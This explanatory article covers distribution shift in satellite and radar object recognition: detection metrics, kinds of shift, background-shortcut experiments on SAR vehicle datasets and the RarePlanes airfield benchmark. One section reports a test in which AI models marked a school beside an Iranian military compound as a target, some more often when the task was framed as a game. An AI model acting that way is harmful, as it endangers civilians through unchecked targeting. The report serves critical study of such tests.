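# Distribution shift in satellite object recognition: what happens when backdrops, airfields or aircraft types change

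## How an aircraft detector learns, how it is scored and what can shift

Satellite object recognition uses software to find and name objects such as ships, vehicles and aircraft in images taken from orbit. Armed forces and commercial analysts use it to watch more airfields than people could search by eye. The software is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until its output fits a set of examples. A detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection in changed conditions, represents a detector's output as a set of triples, each containing a box, a class and a confidence score.

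Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same conditions as the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't. A detector trained on images of desert air bases may miss the same aircraft on snow, and its published accuracy won't reflect this if the test images also came from the desert.

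### From a satellite scene to a trained detector

A satellite image typically covers about 10 by 10 kilometres, according to *FlightScope* (El Ghazouali, Venturini and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of aircraft detectors. At half a metre per pixel, that is 20,000 pixels on each side, more than most networks can process at once, so developers cut the image into tiles. Images in the Airbus Aircraft dataset are 2,560 pixels, or 1,280 metres, on each side, and about 60 tiles of that size would cover one full satellite image. Neighbouring tiles usually overlap, so that an aircraft cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

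People then draw a box around every aircraft and give it a class. HRPlanesV2, the collection that El Ghazouali and colleagues used for training, holds 14,335 labelled aircraft in 2,120 Google Earth images of civil, military and joint airports. The network learns from 70% of the images, developers use another 20% to compare versions of it, and the remaining 10% are for testing.

Training proceeds by small corrections. For each batch of tiles, a loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the human labels into a number. A missed aircraft raises the number, and so does a wrong class or a badly placed box. The computer changes the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. El Ghazouali and colleagues allowed up to 500 passes through the training images. In the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021),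 the procedure looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The quantity a user cares about is the risk itself, the expected loss over every image the detector might process. Nobody can compute that, because nobody has all those images.

Training minimises the average loss over all tiles. If one tile in a hundred shows snow, snowy tiles make up about 1% of the terms in that average, and a detector that fails on all of them can still reach a low average loss. Training can also lead the detector to rely on the background. If nearly all the training aircraft stand on pale concrete, the concrete can help to lower the loss just as wings do. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, is called a shortcut. *Out of Distribution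 Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) works through a case in which minimising average loss gives a large weight to a feature because it correlates with the answer in every training environment, and the model then fails badly where the correlation reverses. Minimising average loss is meant for data from the same distribution as the training set, where no method does better given ample data and no further assumptions.

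If training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and it becomes more precise as the test set grows. Without that assumption, or another in its place, the held-out loss guarantees nothing about the risk on new images. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the images stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. A classifier that was perfect before the flip would then be wrong every time, and no one could detect the change from the unlabelled images alone.

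Real shifts are milder, and their effect on accuracy has to be measured. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, under 213 conditions. They used everyday photographs, not satellite images. All 78 ordinary models scored lower on a new test set than on the original, even though the new set was built to reproduce the original. Accuracy on the original set still predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

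A good score on shifted data may therefore only mean that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues compare a model that drops from 90% to 76% with one that drops from 80% to 75%. The first still scores higher on the new images, but it has lost 14 points and the second only 5. They count a model as robust only if it scores higher on the shifted data than its original accuracy would predict. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and much of the drop in accuracy remained.

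The choice of test images matters for the same reason. If a developer shuffles all tiles and sets 10% aside for testing, tiles from the same airfield can end up in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole locations avoids this. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) did so with road-crash records, testing on one state at a time after training on the others. The RarePlanes satellite dataset covers 112 locations, so developers can do the same with airfields.

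### Scoring a detector

Scoring starts with deciding whether each predicted box is correct. The standard method, which Padilla, Netto and da Silva (2020) describe in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, uses intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

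If an aircraft's true box is 60 by 60 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap by 45 × 60 = 2,700 pixels and together cover 4,500, so the IoU is 0.60. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. For an aircraft half as long and half as wide, the same 15-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.33, which fails at both thresholds. An error of a given size in pixels lowers the IoU more when the aircraft spans fewer pixels, either because it is small or because the image resolution is coarse.

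A true positive is a correct detection, a false positive is a detection with no matching aircraft, and a false negative is an aircraft the detector missed. A second box on the same aircraft is also a false positive. Detection scores leave out true negatives because an image contains countless places where no box belongs. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) writes as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

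Suppose a tile shows four aircraft and a detector returns five boxes. The table lists them from the most to the least confident.

| Box | Confidence | IoU | Right at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
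| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

With all five boxes, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 67%. Keeping only the boxes above 0.8 confidence raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to 50%. F1 is still 67%, although the two settings would suit quite different users.

Average precision (AP) needs no cut-off because it averages precision over all recall levels. In the example, precision is 1 for the first half of the aircraft and 0.75 for the next quarter. The last quarter adds nothing because the detector missed that aircraft. AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. This figure is called AP50 because the boxes had to reach an IoU of 0.5. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the second box fails and AP drops to 0.38.

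Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes, and usually also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the four aircraft above were fighters and the same detector had an AP50 of 0.89 on transports, its mAP at the 0.50 threshold would be 0.79.

Published scores can depend on the calculation method, and some may be mislabelled. Padilla and colleagues scored one set of 24 detections using two accepted ways of smoothing the precision-recall curve and got APs of 26.8% and 24.6%. El Ghazouali and colleagues report a best mAP of 0.995 and a best mAP50 of 0.845 for the detector YOLOv5 on HRPlanesV2. These labels look swapped, because mAP50 uses a lenient threshold and should not be lower than mAP, which also averages in stricter ones.

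### A busy airport and a small strip

Precision also depends on how many aircraft a scene contains. For example, suppose a detector finds 90% of aircraft and makes 10 false detections per scene. At an airport with 100 aircraft, 90 of its 100 detections are correct, so its precision is 90%. At a strip with 5 aircraft, it finds 4.5 on average and still makes 10 false detections, so its precision is 4.5/14.5, or 31%. Recall is 90% at both places, but F1 drops from 90% to 46%, even though the model and the look of the aircraft are the same.

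Bayes' rule gives the same figure. At the airport, the odds that a detection is right are 9 to 1. The strip has a twentieth of the aircraft but as many chances for error, which cuts the odds to 0.45 to 1, or 31%. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this correction for classifiers whose class mix has changed. Without it, a detector may still assign 90% confidence to boxes that are right 31% of the time. Such a detector is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match its actual accuracy.

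The effect on AP depends on where the false detections rank. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a study of medical scans, found in simulations that false detections left AP unchanged when they ranked below every correct one but lowered it when they were spread among the correct ones. With an even spread, the detector in the example would have an AP of roughly 0.81 at the airport and 0.28 at the strip. With five or fewer real objects in a class, the kidney study found standard errors above 0.10, and a single change in the ranking could move AP by more than 0.2. An AP from one visit to a strip with five aircraft is therefore weak evidence of the detector's accuracy.

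Researchers outside aircraft detection have tried several ways to correct AP for the ratio of positives to negatives. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* rescales AP so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. This calculation needs the share of positives among all cases, which is unknown for a detector because nobody counts its true negatives. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) describes a curve that averages precision over the range of positive-to-negative ratios a user might meet.

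*SaRNet* (2021), a search-and-rescue project using satellite images, had no firm record of what was on the ground, so precision was not very informative. Its developers instead set the confidence cut-off by the number of detections per square kilometre. They considered 20 a reasonable maximum and measured recall up to that density.

Precision can fall because the detector is performing worse or simply because an airfield has fewer aircraft. Recall and false detections per square kilometre are therefore safer measures for comparing two airfields, since neither depends on the number of aircraft present. The rate of false detections may well still change, because a rural strip has fewer service vehicles and boarding bridges to mistake for aircraft, and perhaps more farm machinery.

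### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual way to sort shifts starts from the joint distribution P(x,y), which describes how often an image x and a label y occur together. It factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) is how often each kind of image occurs within a class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines the main kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

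In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, P(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a detector trained on images of desert bases is used on images of the same aircraft on snow. One correction weights each training image by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, so a few snowy training images could count for more. If there were none, the ratio would have a zero in the denominator and no weighting could help, so the developer would need to add images of snow.

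In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. This happens when a detector trained on images of large airports is used at a flying club, where most aircraft are light but look the same as the light aircraft in the training images. The small strip above is another example, with "aircraft" and "background" as the two classes.

When the mix of aircraft classes changes, a user can estimate the new mix without new labels. Suppose a model labels 90% of airliners and 20% of light aircraft as airliners. If it labels 34% of the aircraft at a new airfield as airliners, the true share of airliners must be 20%, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. The method works only if each class looks the same as before and no new class has appeared. A detector has no correct label to give a new class. Hodge and colleagues treat the arrival of a new class as label shift, while *Distribution Shifts at Scale*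 (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) calls it semantic shift.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same appearance needs a different label. For example, one customer might count an engineless airframe in a storage yard as an aircraft, while another does not. This difference is not visible in the images, and *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests little beyond new labels and further training. Differences in labelling habits have a similar effect, and Deshmukh and colleagues include looser or tighter boxes among them. If one team draws a 60-pixel square box around an aircraft and another draws a 72-pixel square box with the same centre, both labels are sensible, but their IoU is 0.69, too low to count as a match at a threshold of 0.75.

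Deshmukh and colleagues separately list contextual shift, which covers changes in layout, object scale, density and background. For example, an airliner may be parked at a gate beside a boarding bridge in the training images but alone on a remote stand in the new ones. El Ghazouali and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which one detector drew better boxes around commercial aircraft, possibly because of the boarding bridges beside them. In terms of the formula, such a change is mostly covariate shift, since the image changes but the correct label does not.

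Context needs separate treatment because many detectors first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region. If the proposals cover 70% of the aircraft at a new site and the classifier recognises 95% of those, recall is about 67%, and even perfect classification could not raise it above 70%. A classifier that labels a whole image has no such limit, which is one reason Deshmukh and colleagues give for shift being harder to handle in detection.

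Identifying the type of shift can be difficult in practice. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. If images from a new airfield contain more pale, cross-shaped patches than the training images did, there may be more aircraft or different markings on the ground, and someone has to inspect the images to find out which.

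### What varies from one satellite image to the next

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, name geography, sensors and seasons as common causes of shift. At an airfield, the main sources of variation are these:

| What varies | Example | Usual kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ground surface | Concrete in training, grass or sand in use | Covariate, often with context |
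| Season | Snow cover, long winter shadows | Covariate |
| Resolution | A 30-metre wingspan fills 60 pixels at 0.5 m per pixel and 10 pixels at 3 m | Covariate |
| View angle | A slanted view shows tail fins and the sides of fuselages | Covariate |
| Sensor | Another satellite's colours, or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground by day or night and through cloud | Covariate |
| Aircraft mix | Airliners in training, fighters or light aircraft in use | Label |

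The classification in the right-hand column is largely a convention. Hodge and colleagues, for example, count a changed camera angle among the causes of semantic shift. Ekim and colleagues also grade shifts as near or far. Near shifts occur within one satellite source and come from changes in season, region or cloud, or from an ageing sensor, while far shifts come from a different satellite or type of sensor. Sometimes only the proportions of different kinds of image change. If 5% of the training images show winter and half of January's images do, average accuracy can fall even though every kind of image appeared in training.

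Several of these factors usually change together. *RSPDBench* (2026), a test of how well models perform on degraded satellite images, points out that benchmarks for broad shifts tend to vary many factors at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

In the second half of the *FlightScope* study, El Ghazouali and colleagues tested detectors trained on HRPlanesV2 on the GDIT collection, 338 aerial photographs of parked aircraft, without retraining them. YOLOv5 reached an AP of 0.955, compared with a best score of 0.995 on HRPlanesV2. SSD, an older design, fell from 0.86 to 0.63. If all four figures use the same IoU threshold, YOLOv5 lost 4 points and SSD lost 23 on the same change of data. The airports, image source and image size all differed, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss. YOLOv5's recall on the new images was only 71%, which means it missed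 29 of every 100 aircraft. An AP of 0.955 requires boxes covering at least about 95% of the aircraft, so the recall was probably measured at a stricter confidence cut-off.

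## Changed backdrops: recognition that still works with the object removed

Several conditions changed at once in the *FlightScope* test. A simpler experiment can isolate the background: blank out the object, train a network on what remains and count how often it still gives the right answer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports this experiment on radar images of cars, trucks and armoured vehicles, taken from an aircraft rather than a satellite. Each image contains one vehicle, and the network only has to name it, without drawing a box around it.

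### How grass came to predict the vehicle

One of Shaya's two datasets is MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten types of vehicle that US defence agencies released in the 1990s. More than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a larger dataset built to replace it. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° and then has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Modern networks name about 99% of them correctly.

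The vehicles stood on grass, which produces a speckled radar echo called clutter. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions. Zhou and colleagues (2018) later trained a network on clutter alone, and it got more than 40% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

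This is called shortcut learning. The height, density and water content of vegetation change how it reflects radar, according to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Grass has no natural connection with the vehicle parked on it, but if one type of vehicle stood on damp grass in both the training and the test images, damp grass would predict that type. The collection details that might confirm that this happened are not public.

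Li and colleagues measured how much the clutter contributes to a correct answer. They divided each image into vehicle, radar shadow and clutter, replaced some of these regions with faint noise and recorded how the network's score for the right class changed. The effect of adding clutter depends on what else is visible, so they used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages over the combinations. Let v be the score when only certain regions are visible, with C for clutter, T for the vehicle and S for its shadow. For three regions, the contribution of clutter is

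φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the three contributions combined. Its share was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the vehicle accounted for only 27%.

Part of the cue was brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differed between classes, and it followed the same pattern in the training and test images. Li and colleagues removed this pattern by rescaling the clutter so that every vehicle was, for example, between 3.5 and 5 times as bright as the ground around it. Clutter then contributed less, but large networks still used it, probably through its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

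Researchers found the same problem in ordinary photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested networks on animal pictures from fixed camera traps. The networks did very well at the places they had trained on and poorly at new ones, and performance fell more for classifiers than for detectors. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues moved objects onto other backgrounds, and networks often misclassified objects they had recognised before. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues (2023) swapped the clutter in MSTAR radar test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

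Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. In the MSTAR results, however, ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest test accuracy of the eight networks, 98.2%, and the largest share from clutter. Depending on clutter does not lower a network's test accuracy when the clutter in the test images matches the clutter in training.

### Four versions of each image

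Shaya wanted to know whether newer data had removed the shortcut. ATRNet-STAR, the dataset from Liu and colleagues, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: sandstone, bare soil, factory grounds, city streets and woodland. Shaya used 97,375 of its images, each 128 pixels square. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs. Shaya trained it three times for each test, from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

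The experiment compares four inputs:

- The full image.
- Background only, with a square of zeros over the vehicle.
- Vehicle only, with zeros everywhere outside that square.
- Mask position only, which is a map of where the blank square lies, with no radar image at all.

Shaya trained a separate network on each kind of input and tested it on that same kind. The network trained on vehicles with the surroundings blanked out scored 98.5%. Belloni and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network on images with clutter and removed the clutter only for testing, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. That network had not been trained on vehicles against blank ground, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the loss of the clutter as a cue.

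| Input | MSTAR accuracy | ATRNet-STAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, a blank square 96 pixels wide covers the vehicle, leaving a frame only 16 pixels deep around the edge of the image. The network still identifies almost three in four vehicles correctly. With a square 64 pixels wide, it identifies 74.9%, so the useful signal extends through the clutter beyond the strip beside the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% with the 96-pixel square and 39.9% when the frame was only 8 pixels deep.

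The vehicle alone is enough for a score of 98.5% on MSTAR, so for most images either the vehicle or the background would do. The background-only result therefore doesn't mean that grass supplies three quarters of the score, because the test can't show which cue a network uses when both are present. The Shapley values are better evidence of that. Shaya's square also doesn't separate ground from shadow. At MSTAR's shallow angles, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 10 metres long, and the tip may show beyond the square. Li and colleagues outlined the shadows separately and still found a large contribution from clutter.

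The mask-position control shows that the position of the blank square can't explain the result. Every MSTAR vehicle is at the centre of its image, so the square never moves, but in ATRNet-STAR it follows the vehicle. If buses tended to appear on the left of their images, a network could learn that a blank square on the left means a bus, and the result would look like a background cue. Given only the square's position, the network scored 5.2%, which is twice the rate of guessing but far below 63.3%. The square is also the same size for every vehicle, so a network can't use its size to recognise a bus.

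The official ATRNet-STAR split is more of a concern because it assigns images at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split would put them in both sets. The official split probably has this fault, in which case part of the 63.3% comes from testing on patches of ground that also appear in the training images.

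### The same vehicles on new ground

In ATRNet-STAR's second official test, networks train on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then have to identify vehicles on factory grounds, on city streets and in woodland. Shaya tested all four inputs again this way.

| Input | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
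| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

With full images, accuracy is 74 points lower on new scenes than on the training scenes. The figures for the training scenes come from images that Shaya held back from training. Near-duplicates of the training images may have raised these figures too, so the real drop could be somewhat smaller.

Blanking out the background raises accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, because the ground still affects the answers of a network trained on full images, and almost nothing the network learned about ground carries over. In the background-only row, the ground alone was enough to identify three in four vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. On new ground, accuracy is 6.9%, hardly better than using the position of the square.

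Suppose the radar echo from a vehicle favours a van over a truck by 4 to 1, but the network has learned that the surrounding ground favours a truck by 20 to 1. Combining the two as independent evidence gives 5 to 1 for the truck, which would usually be the right answer in the training scenes. In a new place where the ground has no connection with the vehicle, the correct odds are 4 to 1 for the van, and a network that sees only the vehicle is more likely to estimate them correctly.

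The gain may also arise because blanking out the surroundings during training leaves the network little to learn from except the vehicle, so it may learn the vehicle better. Shaya's test doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of hiding unfamiliar ground later. The gain appeared in all three new scenes but was smaller in woodland (4 points) than on factory grounds (9 points).

Even so, most of the loss remains, because the vehicle-only network also falls, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that drop may still be due to the background. The square is 80 pixels wide and the box around the median vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical "vehicle only" image is ground. The training data was also narrow, with only 11 of the 40 vehicle types shown on bare soil and the other 29 shown only on sandstone.

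Liu and colleagues had already suspected that background interference caused the poor results on this test. The official results for networks using the same kind of radar image range from 12.9% to 33.6%. Shaya came close to the highest of these results by hiding the surroundings, without changing the network.

### A network pretrained on radar images

A network pretrained on photographs learns about radar only from the labelled vehicle images, and training on more radar images might help it tell a vehicle from the ground. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network of the same name on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images from 14 datasets. The network learns to predict features of hidden patches in each image from the rest of the image. A developer then trains it further on a smaller labelled set.

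Shaya tested SARATR-X on the same inputs as ConvNeXt-Small. On full images the two scored about the same, at 99.1% each on MSTAR and 91.3% against 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored higher, by 79.2% to 73.3% on MSTAR and by 67.5% to 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. It made better use of the background in all three runs, a difference that was not visible in the full-image scores.

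On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with full images and 26.1% with only the vehicle visible, so hiding the background helped it too. ConvNeXt-Small scored higher in both conditions, but SARATR-X leads in the official benchmark, 19.5% to 16.5%. Which network scores higher evidently depends on how they are trained. Radar pretraining did not solve the problem of new scenes in either case.

Shaya suggests that predicting hidden patches teaches a network to represent terrain well, which helps within one collection of images but fails outside it. This is plausible because the median vehicle's box covers only 12% of an ATRNet-STAR image, and if the pretraining images are similar, most of the hidden patches contain ground. But Shaya has not tested it, and SARATR-X differs from ConvNeXt-Small in design as well as pretraining. SARATR-X also received enlarged images, and Shaya did not search for the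 best training settings for either network. A fairer comparison would test the SARATR-X design with and without the radar pretraining.

### A school beside a military compound

General AI models that interpret images without task-specific training can also misjudge a building in a misleading setting. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) includes a test on real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

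IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the compound. The researchers asked models to mark military targets with boxes or coordinates, sometimes with a limit of three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline. Each model had 32 attempts. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 attempts (69%) and OpenAI's models never did. The rate for Opus 5.5 was double that of any model from another company, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

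These counts reflect both what a model recognises and what it will do. When the researchers described the exercise as a game, three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times, while Opus 5.5's count hardly changed, at 23. The OpenAI models' zeros therefore don't show that they had recognised a school.

The compound next door may have led the models to mark the school, but the reported results can't confirm this because they include no version of the scene without the compound and no similar school elsewhere. The models may have reacted to the building's size or shape, or marked large buildings generally. A researcher could test this with a control like Shaya's, editing the compound out of the image and counting again how often the models mark the school. All 32 attempts also involve one place, so they show how consistently a model treats that school, not how often it would mark others.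 Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy.

People may have made a related mistake before the real strike. The school was less than 100 yards from the edge of the naval base, and a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite-imagery specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that US planners might not have updated their targets since then. Reports disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg later reported that flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The Vals AI test doesn't show that any of the models it covered was involved.

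### When the surroundings are a fair guide

Analysts routinely use context, and a detector that ignored it would often do worse. In a coarse image, an airliner may be a pale smudge ten pixels wide. The smudge is probably an aircraft if it is on a runway, and probably something else if it is in a lorry park. Aircraft use runways in every country, so this cue should still work at a new airfield. It would fail on a disused runway full of parked cars, but such places are uncommon.

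A shadow is another fair cue, although it lies outside the object. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) got 77.0% on MSTAR from shadows alone, as Shaya reports. The vehicle gives the shadow its shape, and the shadow moves with the vehicle, unlike the grass around it. This suggests testing any cue by asking whether it would still be there, and still point to the same answer, if the object were somewhere else. Shadows are still a limited cue because their shape also depends on the viewing angle.

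A runway is good evidence that an aircraft is present, but usually weak evidence of its type. If only tankers park on a particular apron, the apron predicts tankers until another squadron moves in. This cue is useful to someone who watches only that base and cares about average accuracy, but harmful to someone watching for unusual arrivals, because the network is most likely to misidentify the first fighter that parks there.

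Minab is harder to classify. A building's military status depends on who uses it, which may not be clear from its roof, so its surroundings are relevant evidence. Being next to a base is a reasonable ground for examining a building more closely but a poor one for giving it a final label, especially when a wall separates the two and a mistake could kill the people inside.

### How far the vehicle results apply to aircraft

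Shaya, the sole author, used one main network and one training recipe, and the same limits apply to the paper's further experiments on viewing angles and missing vehicle types. The small network trained from scratch is a useful check, but only for MSTAR. Shaya also capped the ATRNet-STAR training data at 800 images per class in the random-split test, which is probably why the full-image score is 90.8%, below the official 96.0% for a ConvNeXt network. All four inputs had the same cap, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any one score.

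ATRNet-STAR's images are much sharper than most satellite radar images. They resolve details of 12 to 15 centimetres, while Liu and colleagues describe large satellite radar datasets with resolutions coarser than a metre. A blurrier object gives a network less information, so the network may well rely more on the background. This reliance could be even greater for aircraft, because their smooth surfaces return fewer distinctive echoes. Liu and colleagues consider aircraft harder to classify in radar images than vehicles or ships.

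Detection also differs from classification because a classifier has to assign a class even when the vehicle is gone, whereas a detector can return no boxes. A detector that relies on the background would more likely produce false detections on empty parking stands or miss aircraft on unfamiliar ground. Shaya's figures can't be converted into a loss of recall or AP.

Radar datasets of aircraft can allow a similar shortcut. SAR-ACD, one of the datasets Liu and colleagues list, has six types of civil aircraft from three airports. With so few airports, a model can learn to identify a type that appears mainly at one of them by that airport's concrete. Anyone with labelled aircraft images could check for this with Shaya's two main controls, background only and vehicle only, which take two extra training runs for each test.

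## Aircraft detection at airfields the model had never seen

Testing how well a detector works at new airfields requires labelled images of many airfields. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of this kind, also called RarePlanes. It contains 253 WorldView-3 satellite scenes covering 112 locations in 22 countries, in which annotators marked 14,707 aircraft by hand.

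To get varied sites, the team grouped airfields of at least one square kilometre in the US and Europe by climate zone and drew from each group at random. They added seven places by hand because older datasets already covered them. For each site, they tried to pick scenes from different seasons. About 9% of the scenes show snow and 13% show cloud. The aircraft stand on grass, dirt, concrete or asphalt. Each pixel covers 31 to 39 centimetres of ground, so an airliner with a 35-metre wingspan is about 100 pixels wide.

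Shermeyer and colleagues then trained Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and classifies each one. It reached an AP50 of 96.8% when it only had to find aircraft, and 92.2% when it also had to sort civil aircraft into small, medium and large. The first figure is an average over five training runs that differed by only about 0.02 points. This small spread shows that training was repeatable, but it doesn't indicate how much the score would change at a different set of airfields, because all five runs used the same test images.

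### What the RarePlanes test measures

Many of the 112 locations have several scenes from different dates, and the same airfield can appear in both the training and test sets. According to IQT's *RarePlanes Public User Guide*, the team withheld at least one location entirely for testing in every country with at least two locations. In countries with 16 or more, they withheld up to 12.5% of locations. They then moved a random 12.5% of the remaining scenes into the test set, and finally swapped a few by hand to balance the types of aircraft.

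The test set therefore mixes scenes from new and familiar airfields. In a country with many airfields and similar numbers of scenes at each, this method takes about 12.5% of the scenes from withheld airfields and another 10.9% from the rest. Some of the second group come from airfields with only one scene, which are also new to the detector. New airfields probably supply at least half of the test scenes, but the benchmark reports a single score for new and familiar airfields together.

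A new scene of a familiar airfield has different light, some different aircraft and perhaps a different season, but the runways, buildings and painted markings are mostly the same. Testing on such scenes is sensible for an analyst who watches a fixed list of bases and has labelled images of all of them, but too easy for someone who wants to search airfields that nobody has labelled. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), a study of ocean waves in radar images, calls the easier test an interpolation split and the harder one, which holds out whole sites, an extrapolation split.

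Even so, the benchmark score limits how many aircraft the detector can have missed at new airfields. AP can't exceed the highest recall a detector reaches, so this one must have found about 97% of the test aircraft or more at a low enough confidence cut-off. If half of the test aircraft were at new airfields and the detector missed aircraft only there, its recall at those airfields was still about 94% or more.

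That figure applies only to tiles that contain aircraft, because the benchmark left out all the others. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which reuses the same split, reports 5,815 training tiles and 2,710 test tiles. At 512 pixels a side, these tiles together cover at most about a sixth of the collection's 2,142 square kilometres. False detections on the remaining ground, such as empty taxiways and car parks, don't affect the score.

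### Familiar and new airfields compared

IQT Labs, part of an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, later set the harder task of naming the type of aircraft as well as finding it. In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, Van Etten used 14 Russian and Chinese military types and put 85 others into a class called "Other". The detector, YOLTv4, combines the fast detector YOLOv4 with earlier methods for searching very large satellite images. It learned from 2,087 real aircraft, and the test set contained 7,396.

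The score was mean F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 15 classes, so a rare type of bomber counts as much as a common fighter. The best version of the model, which also trained on synthetic images, scored 0.44. Van Etten writes that the model detected aircraft well but that identifying their type was far harder.

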